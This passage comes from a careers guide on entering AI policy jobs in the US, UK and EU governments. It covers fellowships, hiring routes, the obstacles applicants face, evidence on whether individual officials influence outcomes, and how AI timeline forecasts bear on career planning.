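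But AISI's directors had a lot of technical help. The institute has about 200 staff, more than half of them technical. The director leads it jointly with a chief research officer, whom the institute described as one of the government's main sources of technical judgement on advanced AI. The directors' success therefore shows that leaders can do without a technical background if they have good researchers close by and listen to them. It is much weaker evidence that a congressional aide who has to judge a company's claims alone could do the same.

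Only the jobs that involve running or designing tests require a technical background. Most of the others require technical literacy, which a lawyer or historian can acquire. 80,000 Hours says people need to be fluent enough to engage seriously with the technology and the debates about it. A reasonable check is whether someone can read the safety report published with a new model, explain its main result to a friend and name two things the tests did not establish. People with few experts to consult need to know more.

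Obernolte's stalled bill shows that deep expertise has limits too. Specialists who move into general policy jobs may also rarely use their most advanced knowledge.

### Temperament and signs of poor fit

The AI Security Institute advertised in July 2026 for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* to support its research on how AI influences people. It warned off applicants who wanted to do the research themselves, work only on strategy or have a single, clearly defined remit, and those who needed to be "the expert in the room" before they acted. The last warning is especially relevant to researchers, who may have spent years learning to check everything before giving an opinion. But the minister in the hospital example has to decide on Monday, before the second team reports on Tuesday.

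Congress suits people who like interruptions and can switch subjects several times a day. Junior staff there have little say and must accept a fairly strict hierarchy. Agency officials usually have narrower subjects and more predictable hours, but they may wait months for other departments to approve the wording of a sentence. People who need public credit for their ideas will probably be unhappy in either place, since the minister or member normally announces those ideas.

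80,000 Hours warns that long hours, insecure jobs and constant changes of colleagues can cause burnout. It also thinks people need to tolerate uncertainty about whether their work is doing good. In the hospital example, if no attack happens, an official may never find out whether the delay prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

For many people, the hardest part of these jobs is serving a policy they disagree with. In September 2026 a federal judge, George O'Toole, stopped the Trump administration from asking applicants for career jobs how they would advance the President's policies. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that applicants also had to name one or two orders or initiatives significant to them. One union member told the court she feared an honest answer would hurt her application. According to Raymond's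 *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*, OPM had defended the question, saying that it was optional and that hiring decisions could not depend on political beliefs.

Two weeks later, OPM introduced a replacement question that focused less on applicants' politics and more on their ability to follow instructions, according to Wagner's *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (2026). The new question is closer to what the job requires, since career officials have to carry out lawful policies they argued against.

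For example, when officials stopped the reports in June 2026, some CAISI researchers may have thought the public should see their findings. A researcher who disagreed with the decision could reasonably have stayed, because the tests still informed the government, or resigned, because secrecy defeated the purpose of the job. Staying and quietly doing the work badly would have been much harder to defend. Before taking such a post, it helps to consider which instructions would make one leave, since this is harder to judge fairly once a salary and colleagues depend on the answer.

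Someone who never objects is also a poor fit. AISI wanted its director to challenge received wisdom and hold difficult positions with senior people when the evidence required it. In the hospital example, that might mean telling a minister who wants to announce a success that the company has fixed only one of the model's weaknesses. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who would find such conversations unbearable, or who find the politics draining, may do better in research or technical governance outside government.

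## Ways into these jobs

Someone with the right skills may get a government job within weeks or wait more than a year, depending mostly on the route. A member of Congress can offer someone a job as an aide a few days after meeting them. The Horizon fellowship, run by a non-profit, places people in US government offices and think tanks, and its next fellows had to apply by August 2026 to start in summer 2027. The US government has closed or overhauled several schemes since early 2025, and some careers guides still list programmes that no longer exist.

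### Routes in the United States

| Route | Who can apply | Yearly pay | From application to first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship or junior post in Congress | Students and graduates, usually with no advanced degree | Interns often get a stipend; full-time House staff get at least $45,000 | Weeks to a few months |
| TechCongress fellowship | Citizens with technical skills and two years' work or a recent graduate degree | $78,000, or $100,600 with eight years' experience | About six months |
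| Horizon Fellowship | People with expertise in AI or another emerging technology | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by seniority | About ten months |
| American Physical Society fellowship in Congress | Citizens with a physics PhD, or a master's and three years' work | $88,992 | About ten months |
| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists | Roughly $150,000 to $200,000 | Often many months |
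| Ordinary agency post | Usually citizens | Depends on the grade | Months, plus any security clearance |
| Political appointment | People the administration trusts | Depends on the post | Days to many months |

The fellowship terms come from TechCongress (2026), Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) and Illinois Physics' *Now Open*. The American Bazaar reported the expected Tech Force salaries when the scheme began.

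Students and recent graduates usually enter Congress through internships. 80,000 Hours warns that interns won't get to specialise in AI and will probably spend a lot of time answering phones. But they meet people who may recommend them for junior posts, many of which require only a bachelor's degree. After the November elections, January 2027 is an unusually good time for Democrats to look for these posts and a bad time for Republicans.

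People with more experience can start closer to policy by taking a fellowship. An outside organisation pays the fellow to work in a congressional office, which gets an expert at no cost. TechCongress, one such organisation, asks applicants for two essays, a policy memo and a CV with the name removed. Those who pass the first stage have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows spend their first three weeks learning how Congress works and the next three finding an office, and every fellow so far has found one.

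TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, although it had aimed for 20. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democrats, six with Republicans and one at the House Appropriations Committee. One works on privacy for Lori Trahan, and another on chip export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Applications for the 2027 group closed in June, so the next chance to apply is in summer 2027, for a start in January 2028. About a third of fellows stay in government afterwards, and the rest split fairly evenly between non-profits or think tanks and policy jobs in industry.

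Horizon also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its selection process includes a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, then look for a host office in April and May. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, and only for six months. For people who already have policy experience, Horizon has a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Its last deadline was in July. Horizon also runs a part-time remote programme from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends the programme to, among others, mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while they change fields.

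The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs an older fellowship for scientists. Partner societies such as the American Physical Society choose and pay their own fellows, so a physicist or an engineer may have more than one way to apply.

Neither Horizon nor TechCongress appears to publish an acceptance rate. The best available evidence comes from NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service. Its first round drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and later rounds drew 1,300 and then 3,000, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. The odds are now much worse unless the number of places grew as fast.

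Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. These people had already passed a demanding selection and wanted such jobs, so an ordinary applicant can infer very little about their own chances from either figure.

### The dispute over privately funded fellows

Private money pays for many of these fellows. This became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Three senators leading work on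 AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would emphasise human extinction and distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a licensing system might protect both companies from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest.

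Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that its money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and that strict rules would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

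Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report in Fortune as evidence of covert influence. That seems too strong, because Politico found several of the fellows' employers on Horizon's own website. The financial charge is also weaker now that OpenAI's president funds campaigns for lighter regulation, since fellows who favour strict rules are hardly serving the whole industry's interests.

The worry about selection is more serious. An office with no technical staff will often take whichever expert it can get for free, so Horizon affects the advice Congress hears by picking the experts, even if it never tells them what to think. Zwetsloot partly conceded the problem when he said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

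Since then the criticism has spread to the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls, which some fellows had worked on. It reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but it did not establish that the fellow had helped write the bill. It also counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes the programme look less partisan than its critics on either side suggest.

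Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon says its many donors span the political spectrum. The basic arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people who work in government. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. A fellow can partly meet that request by telling the host office, before starting, who is paying and what the funder wants from AI policy.

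### Federal agencies

For decades, graduates who wanted a federal career could apply to the Presidential Management Fellows programme. On 19 February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to it, according to the programme's *Termination of the PMF Program* (2025). Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reported that agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. 80,000 Hours still mentions the programme as a way into the White House.

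The US Digital Corps, a smaller scheme for early-career technologists, lasted longer. Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, reported on a graduation in July, but that doesn't show the scheme is still recruiting. The government now puts most of its effort into US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025.

Tech Force hires technologists for two years. Applicants take a technical assessment, and OPM, the federal personnel office, puts those who pass on a shared list that agencies choose from, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Applicants also need a background check. In summer 2026 officials began a trial in which an AI system conducts the first interview and people review the recording, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government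 hires, sources say*.

Tech Force has been slow to bring in new hires. OPM wanted the first group at work by the end of March. Ten people had started by May, about 60 by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme on cloud security, wrote that the required preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was then temporarily put on leave. Hiring has sped up since the spring, but an applicant would still be unwise to resign from another job before getting a start date.

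Tech Force is also a better way into government than into AI policy. Its recruits mostly work on agencies' technology, so an engineer who wants to advise on advanced AI would probably have to move to another job later.

Agencies also hire people directly, and OPM wants at least a third of their outside recruits in fiscal year 2027 to be early-career, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post takes so long. This advice seems right for a large department but less so for CAISI, where a few dozen people do all the work and a junior tester may know more about a new model than anyone else there.

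Applicants should check which job category a post belongs to. In August, Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that agencies had begun to advertise new posts as Schedule Policy/Career, which lacks the usual protection against dismissal. Such a post may still be worth taking for two years, but it is a poor basis for a 30-year career plan.

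The administration's recruitment may also put off people who want a non-partisan job. In September, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, began a tour of campuses and conservative media, and appeared with influencers who said openly that they wanted their fans to apply (Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers*). Career posts are still formally open to people of any politics.

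### Political appointments and think tanks

The White House personnel office takes applications for political posts, but a candidate normally needs a recommendation from someone the administration trusts. People earn that trust on campaigns, in Congress or at a friendly think tank. A new hiring category, Schedule G, lets agencies hire unlimited political appointees, according to The Contrarian's *The Trump Administration’s March to the Spoils System*, an article strongly critical of the administration. That should create openings for Republicans, but Democrats will almost certainly have to wait until at least January 2029.

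Many people spend that wait at think tanks, where they can publish, keep up their contacts and be ready when their party returns to power. Organisations that do research for federal agencies under contract, such as RAND, serve the same purpose. Think tanks also suit foreigners, who cannot take most federal jobs. The main risk is joining one with a strong party identity too early, because that association can help under one president and hurt under the next.

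### Britain

British departments advertise most policy posts on the Civil Service Jobs website, and outsiders can apply for many of them, including posts above entry level. Some, like the junior AISI post described earlier, do not require government experience. It often takes three to six months, including vetting, to go from application to first day.

The Fast Stream is the civil service's best-known graduate scheme. Recruits start on a little over £30,000 and move between posts for several years. In recent years fewer than one applicant in 25 has got a place. Applications normally open in October and close in November for a start the following September, so anyone who missed the autumn 2026 round will probably have to wait until September 2028. Recruits have limited control over where they go and may never work on AI, so a graduate who mainly cares about AI should apply for individual junior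 posts as well.

Specialists can sometimes get in faster through a fixed-term appointment or a secondment. An official usually has to know of a specialist before a department can use the two-year exception to full competition to appoint them. Publishing useful work, answering government consultations and helping officials with technical questions all make that more likely. PhD students can apply for three-month fellowships at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefings for MPs and peers.

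An MP can hire a researcher within weeks, through an advertisement or a personal contact. Most MPs have only a handful of staff, several of whom deal with constituents, and a junior researcher earns roughly £30,000. Working for an MP who sits on a relevant committee or leads on technology for their party helps a lot. Select committees also employ impartial specialists, who work for Parliament and keep their jobs when the chair changes.

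Special advisers have the least formal route. Government has only a little over a hundred of them, and ministers usually choose people they already know from the party, a think tank or journalism. There is no annual application round. The best opportunities come when a new minister arrives, often with only a few days to put together a team.

### The European Union and other countries

The route to a permanent job in the EU institutions is an open competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office. General competitions for graduates can be years apart. Successful candidates go on a reserve list and still need a department to hire them, so the process can easily take more than a year. New administrators earn roughly €6,000 a month before allowances and EU tax. Applicants need to know two official EU languages, one of them thoroughly.

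Temporary and contract agent jobs are more realistic for most people who want to work on AI soon. The AI Office has used both kinds of contract, though its latest call has closed. Candidates for contract agent jobs usually take tests and join a database that the institutions search when they have a vacancy. The contracts have time limits, but the experience can help someone prepare for a later competition.

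National officials can come to Brussels as seconded national experts. Their employer keeps paying their salary and the Commission adds an allowance, usually for up to four years in total. A specialist at a French or Dutch regulator may find this much easier than a competition, provided the regulator agrees to release them.

Recent graduates can apply for the Commission's five-month Blue Book traineeships, which start in March and October and pay about €1,500 a month. There are well over ten applicants for each place. Members of the European Parliament hire their own assistants, much as British MPs do, and can recruit at any time. Assistants' contracts last no longer than the parliamentary term, and the current term ends in mid-2029.

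Citizens of other countries may face less competition at home. Canada's public service gives preference to veterans, citizens and permanent residents, while Australia's normally requires citizenship. South Korea's AI safety institute is part of a state-funded research institute and Singapore's is at a university, so researchers there may be able to join without entering the civil service. Canadians, Australians, Indians and other Commonwealth citizens can also apply for many British civil service jobs if they have the right to work in Britain.

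### What can shut an applicant out

| Obstacle | Where it matters most | Whether an applicant can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | US agencies, most US fellowships, EU institutions | Only over many years |
| Length of residence | British security vetting | Yes, by waiting |
| Security history | White House, defence and intelligence posts | Partly |
| Party record | Congress and political appointments | Hardly at all once it exists |
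| Former employer | Posts that test or regulate AI companies | No |
| Shares and other interests | Almost every senior post | Usually, at a price |
| Degrees and experience | Fellowships and senior posts | Yes |

Citizenship requirements rule out more people than anything else on the list, though there are a few exceptions in Washington. Permanent residents can get some congressional jobs, although 80,000 Hours says their status makes these jobs even harder to get. TechCongress accepts people with DACA status, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children.

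Most White House posts require a security clearance, which can take from a few months to more than a year. Illegal drug use and close ties to some foreign countries can cause problems but do not always disqualify an applicant, while lying about them often does. In Britain, the clearance for regular access to secret material normally requires about five years' residence, and the highest level requires about ten. Congress is easier because TechCongress fellows do not need a clearance, though committees that handle secrets may be reluctant to take someone without one.

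American campaign donations are public and searchable by name, so a small gift made at 22 can come up when the other party considers the donor for a post at 35. 80,000 Hours warns that a donation can effectively tie a person to one party for many jobs. People who already know which party they want to work for lose little by donating, but others may want to wait. Party ties are less of an obstacle in Britain, where the civil service can appoint people who have been active in a party, as Henry de Zoete's career shows.

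Officials can't undo their past employment, as Collin Burns discovered, but financial interests are easier to deal with because officials can usually sell them. Tech Force lets recruits take leave from their companies and keep their stock, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Tech Force*. This makes the scheme more attractive, but ordinary conflict-of-interest law still applies. For example, an engineer who owns OpenAI shares could probably repair a benefits system but could hardly assess the safety of OpenAI's next model.

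Qualifications take time and money but are otherwise the simplest obstacle. Master's degrees in policy and law degrees are useful in Washington, especially for senior jobs. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees. A famous university is less necessary in Congress. Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many TechCongress fellows arrive with no government experience. Because AI is moving so fast, 80,000 Hours suggests choosing a short or part-time master's over a law degree or PhD.

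### Three applicants in December 2026

An American student who volunteered for a winning Democratic candidate this autumn will finish her politics degree in May 2027. She has too little experience for TechCongress and has missed Horizon's deadline. Her best move is to write now to the campaign staff she worked with, before the new member fills the staff jobs, and to apply for summer internships. She could realistically start as an intern in June 2027 and move that autumn to a job answering phones and letters for a little over $45,000 a year. She would probably get her own policy subjects in late 2029, and these might not include AI. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, she could also apply to it in August 2027 for a junior place at a think tank in summer 2028.

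An Irish lawyer has spent ten years in London advising technology companies on data protection. Irish citizens can work in the EU institutions and in most British civil service jobs, so he could apply in both Brussels and London. The EU's AI Office would suit him well, but he missed its September deadline, and even if it advertises again in the spring he probably wouldn't start until early 2028. In London he could start in July 2027 if he applies for a mid-level policy post in January, gets an offer in April and gives three months' notice. The post would pay around £55,000 to £60,000, possibly less than half what he earns now. He has lived in Britain long enough for vetting, and experience of British AI policy would strengthen a later application to Brussels. Before then he should also check that his second language is good enough, which could be Irish if he remembers enough from school.

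For an engineer at OpenAI who is an American citizen with five years' experience and a large number of shares, CAISI is the obvious place to apply. She might start there in autumn 2027 if it is hiring, but she would have to sell the shares or avoid work on OpenAI's models, and the centre's future is uncertain. Tech Force could take about as long to join and might not let her work on AI policy. The safest plan is to apply to CAISI now and to TechCongress next summer. The TechCongress fellowship could put her in a congressional office in January 2028 and would probably pay $78,000 a year. She would have to sign a statement that she had no conflict of interest, so she might have to sell the shares anyway.

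If the same engineer were an Indian citizen on a work visa, almost none of this would be open to her. AISI would probably be her best chance, because it can hire from almost any country and is used to recruiting from AI companies. She might be in London by autumn 2027, but she could wait years for the clearance to join AISI's most secret discussions.

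## Whether one person in such a job makes a difference

Someone can work on AI policy in government for years without changing anything. The argument for taking such a job because of its effect on the world depends on four claims:

1. Governments will make decisions that matter for how advanced AI turns out.
2. Individual officials affect those decisions, or how well governments carry them out.
3. The person considering the job would do it better than whoever would otherwise get it.
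4. They can be in the job before the important decisions.

All four have to be true of a particular person and a particular job, which is a demanding standard. 80,000 Hours recommends these careers to people who suit them, but even it titled a newsletter on the subject *Many AI policy careers won’t matter*.

### Whether governments will decide anything important

Companies choose what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. AISI cannot demand to see a model, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. If AI starts to speed up its own development, two or three companies might make the most important choices within a few months, before a legislature could hold a hearing.

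Governments have already made some important decisions. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June took two of the world's best models offline within hours. Chip licences affect what Chinese companies can train, and the European Commission can now order a model off the market. Governments will probably face more pressure to act. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

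The June order also suggests that the claim is strongest for work on laws passed before a crisis. In a fast crisis, a handful of people around a president or prime minister will probably make the decisions, and an aide drafting a bill will have little say. Legislators have more influence over what powers those few people have when the crisis comes.

### How much individual officials affect results

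Sceptics can reasonably say that an official is a small part of a large organisation, and that laws, budgets and superiors determine most of what happens. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference individual officials make in AI policy, but economists and political scientists have measured it elsewhere.

The clearest evidence comes from Russian officials who buy goods such as medicines and office supplies. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases made between 2011 and 2016. They used the text of the contracts to sort the goods into narrow categories and compare the prices different buyers paid for nearly identical goods. The average official worked with about five organisations, such as schools and hospitals, and the average organisation worked with about five officials, so the economists could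 see how prices changed when a hospital changed officials.

Officials and their organisations accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, and individual officials accounted for about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as a buyer at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about $10 billion a year. A policy's effect also depended on who applied it. A rule favouring Russian-made goods reduced prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers used it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did.

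This is good evidence that officials who follow the same rules can get very different results. It probably applies best to jobs with many similar cases, such as processing chip licences. It applies much less well to advising a minister on a new AI model, because nobody can use a price to judge the advice afterwards. A Russian buyer also makes the same kind of purchase repeatedly, while an AI adviser may face one important decision in a career.

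*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) compares federal programmes run by career executives with those run by political appointees. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored 1,016 programmes from 0 to 100 on their design, planning, management and results. Programmes under career executives averaged 73. Those under political appointees averaged 69, or 55 if the appointee had worked on Bush's campaign. After adjustment for the size and type of programme and other differences, programmes under appointees still scored about 5 to 7 points lower than those under career executives. Programmes under appointees from the campaign or the party scored a further 9 to 13 points lower.

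The scores have serious problems. Only about 44% of the career executives who took part in the scoring said it reflected real differences between programmes at least sometimes. The gap remained when Gallo and Lewis kept only the agencies where more than half of these executives said so. But career executives ran just 86 of the programmes, and only eight managers in the data had worked on the campaign. Presidents also don't assign managers at random, so some appointees may have inherited programmes that were already failing.

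The study suggests that it matters who runs a body like CAISI, and it gives a reason not to choose that person for loyalty. It is weaker evidence on whether a career scientist would have more influence than an appointee, because the scores measured how well a programme worked, while CAISI's main difficulty has been getting the White House to use its results. An appointee with the President's trust might do better at that.

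Two studies of the US House of Representatives cover jobs closer to those many applicants want. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) asked whether two members became more alike after the same aide had worked for both. They used staff records from 1997 to 2011 and a standard score, averaging about 1, of how well members get bills through Congress. When the offices linked to a member by senior staff scored one point higher, the member's own score was about 0.04 points higher. Links through senior and policy staff, counted together, were associated with slightly more similar voting (a coefficient of 0.028).

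These effects are tiny, and they may only reflect members who already resemble each other hiring the same people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at offices that would share senior staff only in the future, and so should not yet have influenced each other. They found no reliable similarity in effectiveness between these offices, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

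In *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) found a much larger role for staff. They followed about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022 and measured how many bills each office introduced before and after a move. Staff accounted for at least 40% of the gap between offices that introduced many bills and those that introduced few. Aides were also more productive when they worked for an effective member, so an applicant's choice of boss matters a lot.

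The two results are compatible, because Montgomery and Nyhan measured only what an aide carries from one office to the next, while Kao and Ji measured what a whole team contributes. A team can have 18 people, so one aide's share of the 40% is usually small. Most bills also fail in committee, so an aide who doubles the number of AI bills a member introduces may have no effect on the law.

Together, the studies give strong reason to think that officials are not interchangeable, but much less reason to think that one junior official will change a major decision on AI.

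### Whether the applicant would do better than someone else

An official's effect, or counterfactual impact, is the difference between what they do and what the next candidate would have done. This difference may be small in a competitive scheme. If a fellowship has ten good applicants for each place, the person who just misses out is probably almost as capable as the one who just gets in, and may well hold similar views.

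One person makes more difference when the job would otherwise stay empty. The EU's AI Office left its lead scientific adviser post empty for well over a year, and CAISI still has no permanent director. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on U.S. Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) found that agencies with unfilled appointee posts tended to perform worse. That study covers senior posts that need Senate approval, and a president may leave posts empty at agencies that were already in trouble. Still, it suggests that applicants should look for jobs that employers struggle to fill, even if they are less prestigious.

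A harder objection is that most people think they would make better decisions than a stranger. Scott Wiener and Gavin Newsom both wanted to reduce the risks from AI, but Wiener thought California needed SB 1047 and Newsom thought the bill would regulate the wrong models. Someone who cares more about those risks than the next candidate may still be wrong about which rule would reduce them.

The best reply is that some things are mistakes whatever one's politics. Someone who supports the AI Kill Switch Act and someone who opposes it can both see that the Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test. People with rare technical knowledge have the strongest claim to do better than their replacement on points like this, and a much weaker claim on whether to have a kill switch at all.

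### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer is thinking of applying to a government testing centre, and the government will eventually have to decide whether to restrict a dangerous model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that she gets the job before the decision | 30% |
| Chance that the decision depends on her team's work | 20% |
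| Chance that her own advice then settles it | 5% |
| Chance that her advice is right | 70% |
| Chance that the next candidate's advice would be right | 60% |

Multiplying the top three inputs gives a 0.003 chance that she settles the decision. Her advice is right 10 percentage points more often than the next candidate's, so the chance that the government gets the decision right because she applied is 0.003 × 0.10, or 3 in 10,000. She will almost certainly change nothing, but if the right decision would prevent £10 billion of damage, her application is worth £3 million on average, which is why the argument attracts people.

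The result depends most on the gap between the two candidates. If her chance of getting the job is 20% instead of 30%, the answer falls by a third. But if her advice is right 60% of the time instead of 70%, the answer falls to zero, and at 50% it is minus 3 in 10,000, which means the government would be better off without her. No realistic change to the top three inputs can make the answer negative. She can learn something about those three, for example by asking former staff how often ministers used their work, but nobody can tell her whether she is right 70% of the time or 60%.

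If the centre would otherwise hire nobody, and officials without advice would be right half the time, the gap doubles to 20 points and her expected effect doubles too.

The work she would give up also counts. Once she has the job, the 30% no longer applies and her expected effect is worth £10 million. If her present work on AI safety is worth £6 million a year on the same scale, two years in government would mean giving up work worth £12 million, so she should stay where she is. The next candidate's plans also matter, because that person may do something useful elsewhere if she takes the job.

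### Starting a career when AI may change everything in 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published forecasts that, if correct, would make many career plans too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

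The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The group's predicted dates have moved a lot in a year. At the end of 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought progress was slower than in the group's scenario for 2027 and moved his own prediction to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but anyone who had planned a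 career around one of them would have had to change the plan within months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a good plan has to work whether such AI arrives that year or later. Many of the usual routes into government won't work if it arrives in 2027.

| Route for someone applying in December 2026 | Likely start | Time in post by the end of 2027 |
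|---|---|---|
| Aide to a new member of Congress | January or February 2027 | About 11 months |
| Mid-level policy post in Britain | July 2027 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, if it is hiring | Autumn 2027 | About 3 months |
| TechCongress fellowship | January 2028 | None |
| EU AI Office | Early 2028 | None |
| Horizon fellowship | Summer 2028 | None |
| British Fast Stream | September 2028 | None |

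People who take the forecasts seriously have good reason to take the fast routes. An aide who starts in January could work on the AI bills that Democratic committee chairs take up in the spring. Kao and Ji found that staff affected an office's output as soon as they joined, although the staff in the study had already worked in another office. 80,000 Hours recommends focusing on AI earlier in a career if the most important decisions will come in the next three to five years. The November forecasts suggest more urgency than that advice does.

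Slower routes make sense if the dates move back again or if important decisions continue after 2027, which seems likely. G20 leaders won't sign the Manchester Compact until November 2027 at the earliest, and someone will then have to check that countries comply. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. A slower route can also lead to a more senior job. In a crisis, an official with five years' experience is more likely to advise the minister than someone who joined Whitehall six months earlier, who may be taking minutes.

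For some people the best choice is not to pursue such a job. A researcher who already tests models at an AI company could lose much of 2027 to applications, vetting and learning how a department works. They could still help officials from outside, for example by sending BIS comments on its data centre rule before 19 January. If AI can soon do most office work, a student who plans to become a senior official in 2040 may find that the usual promotion route no longer exists. Governments will presumably still want a human to sign a licence or answer to Parliament, but they may need far fewer junior staff to prepare the papers.

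A fast route that also teaches skills useful in 2030 looks best for most people who are not already doing important work on AI. A job with a member of Congress or a British policy post would do both. These forecasts make it hard to justify a five-year PhD as preparation for government, though it may still be worth doing for the research.

### Ways to do harm

A person in such a job can also make things worse, so the engineer's number can be negative. 80,000 Hours names three ways this can happen in US government jobs and warns that a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report.

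Officials and aides can lead people to associate AI safety with one party. An aide who uses an AI bill mainly to attack President Trump may please their boss, but makes it harder to win the four Republican votes the bill would need in the Senate. Partisanship could also weaken aides' own influence. Kao and Ji found that staff contributed little to the ideological gap between the parties, but accounted for about 80% of the differences between offices on less partisan issues. If AI becomes as partisan as abortion or gun control, aides who understand it will probably have less influence over AI policy.

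Tests can also reassure people falsely. AISI's founders tried to prevent this by refusing to declare any model safe, but they cannot control how others use AISI's work. A minister under pressure may tell Parliament that experts have tested a model without mentioning that they had four days and tested only for cyberattacks. Companies have an even stronger reason to quote only the reassuring parts. An official can reduce the danger by stating a test's limits in the same sentence as its result, which makes the limits harder to leave out.

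Finally, officials can block something useful. The export order, for example, cut off partners who were using Mythos to find and fix security flaws. Officials can expect an inquiry if they allow a model that causes a disaster, but they will probably never find out if they block one that would have prevented a disaster. Even well-meaning officials therefore have a reason to be too strict, while ministers have a reason to be too lax because they want to attract investment.

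These risks are a reason to avoid jobs far beyond one's experience, and to ask people who disagree with a proposal to look for its flaws before it reaches a minister. They don't mean that cautious people should avoid government, because the next candidate could make the same mistakes.

### Capture, seen from both sides

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve a group they are supposed to oversee, or another outside interest, instead of the public. One common explanation is the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the organisations that want to influence it. In AI policy, two sets of critics accuse nearly opposite groups of regulatory capture.

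The first set thinks AI companies have too much influence. Officials depend on the companies for access to models and for much of what they know about those models, and they may also hope to work for the companies. Kao and Ji report that House staff often leave to become lobbyists. Even without a bribe, an aide who expects to do the same has reason to avoid annoying a company that might be hiring next year.

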